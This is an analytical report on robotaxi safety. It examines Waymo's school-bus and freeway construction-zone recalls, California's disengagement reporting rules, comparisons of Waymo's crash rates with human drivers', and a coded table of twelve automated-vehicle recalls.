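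The formula also overstates how well the safeguard works, because it assumes that an agent's mistakes are independent of the car's. Agents depend on the car's cameras, so if glare or a passing lorry makes a scene hard for the software to interpret, it is likely to be hard for them too. The questions come mostly from such scenes, so an agent's error rate on them may be higher than on ordinary pictures of school buses.

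An agent who wrongly answers "No" can send the car past a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily. Waymo could therefore let agents make a car more cautious near a possible school bus but not less, or require a second agent to confirm a "No". According to Waymo's account of remote assistance, its cars can reject an agent's advice, and here the extended stop arms would have been a good reason to do so.

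One wrong answer doesn't show how often agents get such questions wrong. Correct answers leave no public trace, so human confirmation may have prevented many violations. Forty days earlier, in a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software and the agents use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo designs the agents' interface. Waymo's answers aren't in the public file.

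### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed PE25013 and replaced it with recall query RQ26006. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the opening document, reports that the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but the agency hasn't found that the remedy failed.

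The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, and neither news account explains the difference. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that these 2,895 are nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. Most of Waymo's other vehicles are presumably newer cars with the sixth-generation system, which the recall didn't cover.

Austin's public figures show 19 violations before the hotfix was complete and only a handful afterwards. If NHTSA counted all 19, it must know of at least 20 later incidents for the "majority" to have come after the hotfix, and most of those can't come from the district's published count. They may come from other cities or from Waymo's own logs, since the agency had asked for every case the company knew of. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal, which is too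 few to make up the difference alone. The totals are confidential. The opening document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could not explain why that number is so much lower than 19.

A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The affected software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks (invented figures), most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. More people were also looking for violations in the later period.

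The most likely explanation for the later incidents is that the recall dealt with one fault among several, though more than one explanation may be true. Waymo's phrase about "increased rates" and the videos in which cars never slowed both support this. So does Waymo's statement, quoted by Koopman, that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would not need such data to correct a priority between two goals, but the data would help a perception system that has trouble telling active signals from inactive ones. The car's query on 12 January suggests the same difficulty.

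The repair may also have been incomplete, so a wrong forecast could still make a car move in situations the new ranking didn't cover. Agents' wrong answers caused at least one case. A later software release could have brought the fault back or introduced a new one, as the August release did, though there is no public evidence of this.

Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. The last Austin violation on public record was on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). A violation is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it, so some may have gone uncited, but Austin does have cameras. The district's count rose by five in the eight weeks after the hotfix, and at that rate about a dozen more would have followed in the 20 or so school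 weeks between March and the query. If Waymo's claim is complete and the cameras were still in use, its cars very probably did improve.

But an update that every car had received by November 2025 can't explain an improvement that began in March 2026. Waymo may be right that its cars now stop for school buses, even though the remedy it described in the recall was inadequate.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether Waymo's cars had always passed school buses illegally or started in autumn 2025. He argues that Waymo must know, and that either answer is uncomfortable. If the problem was old, Waymo's monitoring missed the violations or the company failed to act on them. If it was new, the company's testing missed it, and the millions of miles driven by earlier versions were a poor guide to the safety of this one.

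As of early December 2026, the NTSB had published only preliminary facts and had not determined a probable cause for the January event. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in early 2027 at the soonest.

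## Checking whether a fix removed the failure

A company's report that every car has its new software doesn't show that the failure has stopped. NHTSA is now asking whether Waymo's school-bus remedy worked, a year after the last car received it. An outsider can do a rougher check from public files by finding what the company changed, when the last affected car got the change, how many similar events followed, and how much the cars drove in that time.

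Freeway construction zones are a good case to practise on because Waymo tried several fixes in 2026, and its cars drove into closed lanes again after each one.

### What the company changed

Recall 26E035, from June 2026, covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. In the 2 July version of the recall report, Waymo describes almost every kind of change that can be made to a driving system.

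| Kind of change | Recall 26E035 | How to read a later event |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition (probably a trained model) | Better recognition of freeway construction zones | If the cones and signs were in plain view, recognition is still weak |
| Priority | More weight for construction zones against other freeway hazards | If the car recognised the zone and entered anyway, the ranking is still wrong |
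| Map or route data | Operational changes to identify planned closures | If the road authority had announced the closure, the data failed |
| Operating scope | Limits on freeway driving, lifted from 25 June | During the limits, a car strayed outside its approved roads |
| Remote assistance | More ways to help a car that has entered a zone | Only the time spent inside the zone is relevant |

The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. That reduces the danger to workers but doesn't keep the car out.

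Some of these changes remove a fault, and others keep cars away from the situation that exposes it. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall with freeway restrictions as the interim remedy, much as Waymo's interim flood remedy relied on weather limits and maps. While such a limit lasts, it protects people at least as well as a repair would. But a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, so a lack of incidents under restrictions is no evidence that the software has improved. Similarly, if cars enter fewer planned closures because their routes avoid listed ones, they may be no better at recognising an unlisted one.

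Both versions of the report are worth reading because they describe the production vehicles differently. Waymo wrote in the 17 June version that these vehicles "operate using the latest scope of operation", and in the July version that they receive the latest software release. Anyone who saved only the June version would have a record of the restriction and a vague promise of "software improvements".

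### Six cars in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area

The recall covers two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo describes a perception gap, writing that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. The software may have missed the signs altogether or detected and misread them.

On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo attributes this to the cars giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The failure would be a perception gap if a car classified the space beyond the cones as open road, or a policy error if it recognised the closure but rated it less dangerous than, say, a lorry merging from the other side. Both may have happened at once, and the seven cars may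 have failed for different reasons.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). An abrupt reaction to merging traffic fits the explanation about priorities. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, because a car that hadn't recognised the closure would also have treated the empty lane as a good way to avoid the merging traffic.

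The Phoenix events should therefore get the code "perception gap, stated", and the Bay Area events "perception gap or policy error, not separable". Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes all the incidents as failures to recognise ramp closure signs. A coder working from that article would record 13 perception gaps and miss the possibility that the Bay Area events involved an error in priorities.

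Random faults in individual cars are a very unlikely explanation for seven entries into closed lanes in one day. If such a fault caused a car to enter in one encounter out of 1,000, and 50 cars met closed lanes that day (both figures are invented), the chance of seven entries would be about one in ten trillion. A flaw in the software the cars share would easily explain them. That flaw could be a learned blind spot, but a hand-written priority would repeat the mistake just as reliably.

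For the same reason, seven cars aren't seven independent tests. If they all drove through the same row of cones, the software failed one test seven times. Waymo doesn't say how many closures were involved or how many of its cars passed the same cones correctly. If all seven cars that reached a closure went in, the layout of the closure was probably enough to cause the error. If 70 reached it and seven went in, something that differed from car to car, such as the traffic alongside, must have mattered too.

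It is also unclear why Waymo didn't route the other cars away after the first one's mistake. Either the cars entered too close together for Waymo to reroute them, or nobody at Waymo noticed in time.

### When each fix was complete

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has operational measures in place |
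| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install the remedy |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | The last car receives the remedy |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update; a car tries to pass a police traffic break |
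| 9 November | Three more closed-lane events |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public, as does Waymo's wider freeway pause |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

An event counts against a fix only if the car involved already had it. Waymo began sending cars back to freeways four days before the last car received the update. The recall report doesn't show whether the first cars to return had been updated, so some may have driven there with the old software. It is therefore safest to count events from 29 June. The overlap makes no difference here, because the next listed events came in October. It matters more in the school-bus case, where several disputed violations may have occurred during Waymo's rollout.

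Waymo had tried to fix the problem before the June software. After the Phoenix events, it restricted freeway driving until it had measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". The Bay Area events followed within a month. They are limited evidence against the April measures because those measures were operational and responded to missed ramp signs, while the cars in May drove between cones.

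The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the report on recall 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The wording suggests that the update was another measure to keep cars away from closures, and that it would only partly do so. The news accounts don't establish whether every car had received it by 9 November. The update is easy to confuse with the remedy for police hand signals, which Waymo completed on the same date, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes when it filed.

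### California's restriction and Waymo's reply

California's DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway driving after concluding that it posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

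The DMV had let Waymo return to freeways after the May events. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman as saying the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". So the DMV was judging the earlier fix as well as the new incidents.

Waymo also paused freeway service outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it paused the service to "evaluate our performance".

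Waymo replied that the encounters on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it puts safety first. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and it points to a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have. It described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology.

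Nobody has reported a collision in any of the 11 autumn closed-lane events, which counts in Waymo's favour. But 11 events are too few to rule out quite a high risk per entry. If the chance of a collision on each entry were p, the chance of none in 11 would be (1 − p)¹¹, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 24%, even before allowing for cars that entered the same closure together. The description "isolated" is harder to accept, because on several days more than one car made the same mistake, though the entries may be rare compared with the miles Waymo drives.

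### Why the counts and dates differ

The recall report lists 13 spring events (1 + 5 + 7), which is consistent with the press count of "more than a dozen". Thirteen is a minimum, because Waymo writes that it restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events", and it doesn't describe the others.

Even the recall's date varies between sources. NHTSA's acknowledgement gives the manufacturer's report date as 12 June, but the June version of the report has a submission date of 17 June, and newspapers covered it on 18 June. Waymo decided on the recall on Monday 8 June, so it had five working days, until 15 June, to report the recall. It probably first notified the agency on 12 June, but a reader who saw only the 17 June date might wrongly conclude that it missed the deadline.

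The autumn figures are harder to reconcile across sources. Rivers, drawing on the recall documents, reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. The DMV's statement mentions three cars in a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the police traffic break the next day. KQED wrote on 17 November that both incidents happened "last week", which would put them closer to the 9th.

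The Burlingame cars and the three cars of 9 November were probably two separate groups. Associated Press gives the DMV's exact date for Burlingame, 5 November, which falls within the period of the first eight events, whereas KQED says only "last week". If they were the same cars, one of the dates is wrong, and whether the cars had the 6 November update depends on which one. If Waymo counted each car as one event, as it did in the spring, the Burlingame cars account for three of the eight and leave five that the DMV didn't describe. The DMV doesn't mention 9 November either. The events it left out may have happened in another state, or the department may have based its order on the incidents it had already examined.

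The start date of Waymo's wider pause is uncertain by a day or more. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* dates it to Wednesday 18 November, but the Associated Press quoted Waymo's statement about it on the 17th.

### The police traffic break

In a traffic break, police slow every lane of a freeway by driving in front of the traffic. On 6 November the California Highway Patrol was doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to get past. According to Rivers, the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Potter describes an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

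The car presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to drive around them. It may have failed to identify what they were doing and treated them as ordinary slow traffic, or it may have identified a police operation and still given too much weight to making progress. Video from outside the car can't show which happened, so the code is "cannot be determined".

This event shouldn't automatically count as a recurrence of the construction-zone failure. The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", and none of the reports places this traffic break in one. The car could have tried to pass even if the June software worked as Waymo described.

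It is also unclear which recall covers the behaviour, if either does. Rivers discusses it under recall 26E086, on closed freeway lanes, and Hogan under the recall on manual traffic control. Waymo describes the second recall as concerning intersections, so it fits the traffic break badly. The break might be one of the eight events in the first recall, whose period ends on the same day, but neither account confirms that. Either way, Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably handle both construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reopens freeways.

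### Why cars entered closed lanes again

The simplest explanation is that the June remedy left part of the original fault in place. Cones marked the closed lanes both in May and on 9 November, and the descriptions of the defect are also similar. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which, like the June wording, combines recognition with response. He credits the phrase to the DMV but links to the recall report, which is the more likely source. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify and address the root causes, but it left the entry for the cause blank in both June and July. It may have repaired what it had found and missed something else.

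The June update changed recognition and priorities together, so the recurrence doesn't show which of them was still wrong. If the failure had not recurred in the autumn, it would have been just as unclear which change had helped.

A later software release could also have introduced a new fault with the same outcome, as a change in prediction did with school buses in 2025. The apparent three-month gap between the remedy and the next listed events is consistent with this explanation, but it could easily have been luck. Waymo's spring list includes events on three days. Waymo began freeway service in 2025, so by the end of 18 May it had offered that service for at least 138 calendar days, some of them under restrictions. At that rate, one would expect 3 × 94/138, or about two, event days in the 94 days from 29 June to 30 September. The chance of none would be e^(−2.04), or about 13%, and higher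 if freeway service began well before the end of 2025.

The autumn list may leave out earlier events. It begins on 1 October, a convenient date from which to search records, and neither Rivers nor Wilkins reports whether the first event happened that day. Waymo may have searched only from that date.

More driving and better reporting might explain some of the increase. Freeway service began in three areas and had reached five by November. The fleet had probably grown too, but by less than the recall counts of 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November suggest. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, while the November recall also covers the sixth generation. Waymo and the DMV were both watching for closures more closely by then. The remedy itself may have made events easier to find, because a car that can detect that it may be in a construction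 zone can also flag the event in its logs.

The spring list has 13 events and the autumn list has 11. The failure rate per closure fell if Waymo's cars encountered more than about 85% (11/13) as many closures after the remedy as before it. They may well have, since Waymo had more areas and probably more cars, so the remedy could have reduced the rate even though the number of events barely changed. But more driving can't explain why cars with the new software entered coned-off lanes at all, because cars without the fault would have responded correctly however many closures they encountered.

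The best explanation on the public evidence is therefore that the fault was only partly repaired, and increased driving may have hidden some improvement. A new fault is also possible, especially if the autumn events began just after a software release.

### What a regulator would need to see

Replays would help most. Waymo can run recorded sensor data from the autumn events through different versions of its software and compare the resulting paths. It would also need to search the summer's logs, using the same method for the whole period.

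| Evidence | The old fault remained | A later release added a new fault | More driving or better reporting raised the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn scenes replayed on the June software | The car enters | The car stays out | The car enters |
| Entries per 1,000 closed lanes encountered | Little change after June | Falls in June, then rises after a later release | Falls or stays level while the count rises |
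| Full search of the July to September logs | Finds earlier entries | Finds few or none before the release | Finds entries that nobody had counted |

The first and last readings can both be true, so the replay alone isn't enough. The regulator would also need to know which software version each car was running, when the car first recognised the cones, and how much weight it gave to the closure and the surrounding hazards. NHTSA has already asked Waymo for much of this kind of material in its school-bus investigation.

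The DMV hasn't published a timetable or a standard for "effective corrective actions", but the standard could be numerical. If cars encounter n closures without entering any, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such encounters. They would have to include varied layouts, lighting and traffic, because 30,000 passes of the same cones would amount to little more than one test. Test drives with specialists aboard can supply some of these encounters. If a specialist takes over before a car reaches the cones, the regulator would have to count that encounter as a possible failure unless a replay showed that the car would have stayed out.

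## Counting failures: disengagement filings, crash rates and recalls

When a specialist takes over from a Waymo car before it reaches a row of cones, people outside the company may never hear of it. California used to require companies to report such takeovers during tests, called disengagements, but ended that requirement in 2026. Outsiders can still count crashes and recalls, but neither count includes faults that a test driver caught in time.

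### What California counted as a disengagement

From 2014, companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements every year. California DMV (2026) gives both the old definition of a disengagement and its proposed replacement. Under the old one, a disengagement in a car with a test driver meant that the system had detected a failure and switched off, or that safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". In a car without a driver, it meant that the system had to be switched off to protect the car, its occupants or the public.

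The definition left the company to judge whether safety had required the driver to take over. A driver who grabs the wheel when a cyclist wobbles may have prevented a crash or interrupted a car that was about to slow down anyway.

Companies also had to describe the facts behind each disengagement in plain language, including the weather, roadworks and traffic. They didn't have to name the part of the system that failed, though some named perception, prediction or planning. Each used its own wording, so the same phrase from two companies might not mean the same thing.

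An earlier draft of the new rules would have fixed much of this. It kept disengagement reports and made them monthly, according to Mondaq. Companies would have chosen a primary cause from a fixed list, with separate entries for mapping, perception, prediction and motion planning, and added a secondary cause if there was one. They would also have given the software version. This would probably have been the most useful public data for finding learned blind spots.

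The industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports, according to the California DMV's final statement of reasons. The department dropped them in a December 2025 revision, which Transport Topics covered in *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. It adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

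### What companies report now

| New report | What it covers | Limits for finding blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver took over because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably | May leave out a car that worked as designed and drove badly |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car got stuck: where, for how long, who moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle | No entry for the cause |
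| Hard braking in tests | The car lost at least 3 metres a second of speed, braking at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | No entry for the cause; leaves out slower streets, including many near schools |
| Miles driven | Monthly totals for testing, with and without a driver | No count of encounters with any particular situation |

The new reports on system failures are the most direct replacement for the old disengagement reports, but the changed definition could exclude learned blind spots, which need not involve any malfunction. Cruise's system, for example, apparently worked as designed in the 2023 pedestrian crash. If a test driver had been on board and braked in time, the company could have argued under the new rule that there was no system failure to report.

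The cause categories are also coarser. A company must choose from a list that includes types of software issue, types of hardware issue, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. Perception, prediction and planning are no longer on the list. The DMV can ask for more, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data and camera footage that shows which objects the system was tracking, but the rule doesn't require it to publish what it gets.

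The department explained the change by saying that test drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons. That is a good argument against relying on the totals but a weaker one against collecting the descriptions, since someone classifying them could have set the routine cases aside. The new reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 at the earliest, so there is little to analyse yet.

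### Why miles per disengagement ranks companies badly

The last full release covers December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They drove 4,498,066 miles the year before, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and 9,068,861 the year before that, according to The Robot Report. Driverless test miles fell from 3,267,792 to 552,895 between those two earlier years, probably largely because Cruise lost its driverless permits in October 2023.

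The DMV warns, with good reason, that disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Commentators often compare companies anyway, dividing each one's miles by its disengagements and ranking the results.

Disengagement figures omit many relevant miles. Companies didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which cover service to the public, so the figures exclude Waymo's most routine driving. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running, according to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026), so it has no disengagement rate.

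Companies also test in different places. Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies run identical software that disengages once every 10,000 miles on quiet streets and once every 1,000 miles downtown. If the first company drives 90% of its miles on quiet streets and the second drives 90% downtown, the first will average one disengagement about every 5,300 miles and the second one about every 1,100. The second company will look almost five times worse, even though its software is the same and it may be learning more.

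Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calls this "a sharp decline". In the example above, however, the choice of streets alone produced a larger difference than this threefold drop. Nuro's software may have gotten worse, but we can't tell from these figures without knowing its routes and its instructions to test drivers for both years.

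Test drivers also differ in how readily they take over. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though its tests will be safer. Lin and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the event and the ability people want to measure, since even an accurate count of disengagements doesn't measure how safely a company's cars drive.

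Sorting disengagements by cause has the same weaknesses and some new ones. When companies' reports are pooled, the result mostly reflects whichever company reports the most disengagements. If one company reports 900 disengagements, of which 20% involve perception, and another reports 100, of which 80% do, the pooled share is 26%, even if the second company drove ten times as far.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from California's filings and federal crash reports that perception and classification errors are the main type of failure. The paper gives no count of coded causes, so readers can't check the ranking. Its mileage figures are also unreliable. It lists 9.83 million test miles for Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai in 2023, more than the state's total for all companies. Ward's grouping of the 2023 descriptions can't settle the ranking either,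 because it depends on how the companies worded them.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Crash rates avoid some of these problems because injury counts depend much less on a test driver's caution. Only Waymo has driven enough driverless miles and published enough detail for a serious comparison.

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method for Waymo's count, but they are approximate because they treat the human benchmark as known.

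| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from its federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways and adjusts each city's human rate to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the injury figure, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this last adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

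San Francisco affects the result most. It accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers, based on Waymo's benchmark for the city of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Even if that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, which seems unlikely, the overall reduction would still be about 75%, down from 82%.

The figures for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes on average over 8.6 million miles, with about a 15% chance of having none.

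Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The latest figures are nearly the same, at 93% and 96%, although the fleet has now driven almost five times as far.

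In its September 2026 update, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and writes that at least 841 people avoided injuries. That figure is 1,024 minus 183, so it depends on the benchmark as much as the percentages do.

### What outside critics and researchers add

The best independent check is an IIHS study that compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different outcome and later years, so both results can be right.

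CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) objects that the benchmark includes old cars. New cars with modern driver assistance would probably crash less, so Waymo's advantage over them would be smaller. The objection is fair when choosing which technology to buy, but the actual mix of cars on the street is the better comparison for a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Quartz (2026) also reports the objections that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that data on catastrophic crashes are limited. At the national rate of roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, crashes involving human drivers would have killed three or four people over the distance Waymo has driven. Even no deaths over that distance would therefore be only moderate evidence about Waymo's fatality rate. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

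In November, Waymo responded to California's freeway ban by citing its low rate of serious crashes. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it offers no direct evidence about how safely the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

Lin and colleagues point out that an operator usually has the most complete mileage and sensor records, and also has an interest in the result. Waymo reduces this problem by listing the federal report numbers behind its crash counts, which lets others recheck the crashes, though they can't recheck the mileage in the same way.

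### Fewer crashes, and still a blind spot

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall but much less safe in one kind of situation. Let s be the share of human injury crashes that happen in a given situation, and let r be the fleet's crash rate in that situation divided by the human rate. The fleet's overall rate, relative to human drivers, is the sum of s × r over all situations. For Waymo's injury crashes, that sum is about 0.18.

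Suppose, using invented figures, that one situation accounts for one in 1,000 human injury crashes and that robotaxis are ten times as dangerous in it as human drivers. That situation adds 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the sum. If Waymo removed the fault completely, its reduction would rise from 82% to about 83%, a change well within the interval in the table. A serious blind spot can therefore exist without noticeably changing the average.

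Many known blind spots contribute even less to the injury figures because they have injured nobody. Examples include Waymo's collisions with chains and gates, its illegal passes of school buses in Austin, and its entries into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026. A car that passes a loading school bus avoids hitting a child only if no child is crossing at that moment, which doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

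Splitting the total by crash type helps a little. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. These 88 front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes. Other drivers may have caused most of them, but some may have followed unnecessary braking by the robotaxi, and the totals don't separate the two.

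An average crash rate also doesn't show when failures happen. The usual confidence interval for the rate assumes that crashes are independent, but cars with the same software can fail together, as seven did in one day in the Bay Area, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 271 million miles also include years of driving on older software, so a fault introduced in last month's release would barely change the average.

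The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's total, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. It counts the same in the crash rate whether the car was driving sensibly or too fast for a street full of children.

### Twelve recalls, coded

Recalls do describe behaviour, so they are more useful for sorting failures by class. In the table, "mixed" means the record has evidence of errors of more than one class, and "undetermined" means the record doesn't establish the class for most of the events. The confidence rating applies to the class, or to the most likely explanation if the class is undetermined.

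| Date | Operator and recall | Trigger | Failure class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Cruise 23E-029 | Collision with an articulated bus | Prediction error | High; stated |
| November 2023 | Cruise 23E-086 | Car dragged a pedestrian after hitting her | Mixed: perception gap, policy error | Medium; from the consultants' analysis |
| February 2024 | Waymo 24E-013 | Two collisions with one towed pickup | Prediction error | High; stated |
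| June 2024 | Waymo 24E-049 | Collision with a utility pole | Undetermined: perception or policy | Low |
| May 2025 | Waymo 25E-034 | 16 collisions with chains and gates | Undetermined: perception gap likely for chains | Low |
| May 2025 | Zoox 25E037 | Cars might set off beside a person on the ground | Perception gap | High; stated |
| December 2025 | Waymo 25E084 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Mixed: prediction error, policy error | High for the stated mechanism; low for all events |
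| December 2025 | Zoox 25E090 | 62 unnecessary lane crossings | Mixed: perception gap, policy error | Medium for perception; low for policy |
| By May 2026 | Waymo 26E026 | Car entered a flooded road | Policy error | Medium; stated |
| June 2026 | Waymo 26E035 | 13 entries into construction zones | Undetermined: perception gap in Phoenix, open in the Bay Area | Medium for Phoenix; low for the rest |
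| November 2026 | Waymo 26E086 | 11 closed-lane events | Undetermined: perception or policy | Low |
| November 2026 | Waymo, on manual traffic control | Collision after the car lost sight of an officer | Undetermined: perception or policy | Low |

The table leaves out the 2022 Pony.ai and Cruise recalls, a 2024 Cruise recall for unexpected braking, and two other Zoox recalls from the first half of 2025. Because it has only 12 entries, adding these five could change every share.

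| Class | Recalls in this class alone | Recalls that involve it, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception gap | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Prediction error | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Policy error | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Mixed | 3 | | |
| Undetermined | 5 | | |

In the two right-hand columns, a recall can count towards more than one class. The lower figure counts only recalls where the record supports that class of error, and the higher figure adds those where it remains possible. Prediction errors have the narrowest range because companies tend to describe them plainly, for example by saying that the software predicted the bus would keep moving when it didn't. Perception and policy have wide ranges because Waymo often names both, joined by "or" or "and/or".

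One could therefore cite eight recalls to argue that perception is the main weakness of robotaxis, or nine to argue that policy is, but many of the same recalls appear in both counts.

### Why these aren't the true shares of failures

Eight of the 12 recalls are Waymo's. Waymo drives most of the driverless miles in the United States, so it has had the most chances to encounter an odd tow truck or a flooded road. The shares therefore mostly describe several generations of one company's software. They are poor evidence about Tesla, which relies on cameras alone and has no recall in the table.

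Ranking companies by recalls per mile wouldn't be fair either. A company that recalls its software for a rare fault will look worse than one that installs the same repair but decides there was no safety defect. The number of vehicles in a recall also doesn't measure how serious it is. Rivers notes that each of Waymo's two November recalls appears to cover its whole fleet, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

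The companies also write the descriptions. Cruise attributed its bus collision to a specific wrong inference, while Waymo left the cause blank in several recall reports. If companies admit some kinds of error more readily than others, those kinds will be overrepresented among the cases that can be classified. Excluding the five undetermined recalls and calculating percentages from the other seven would carry any such bias into the result.

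The number of events behind a recall ranges from one car in the flood recall to 62 instances in Zoox's lane-crossing recall. The counts in the table total about 120 events, excluding Zoox's recall on people beside its cars and using the 12 citations that Waymo linked to its school-bus defect. About half of those events are Zoox's lane crossings. Zoox therefore contributes little to a count of recalls but dominates a count of events, which may simply be because it searched its logs more thoroughly.

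A failure that nobody notices can't lead to a recall, and bystanders can rarely see a missed detection that causes no contact. Perception gaps therefore probably look rarer in recall records than they are.

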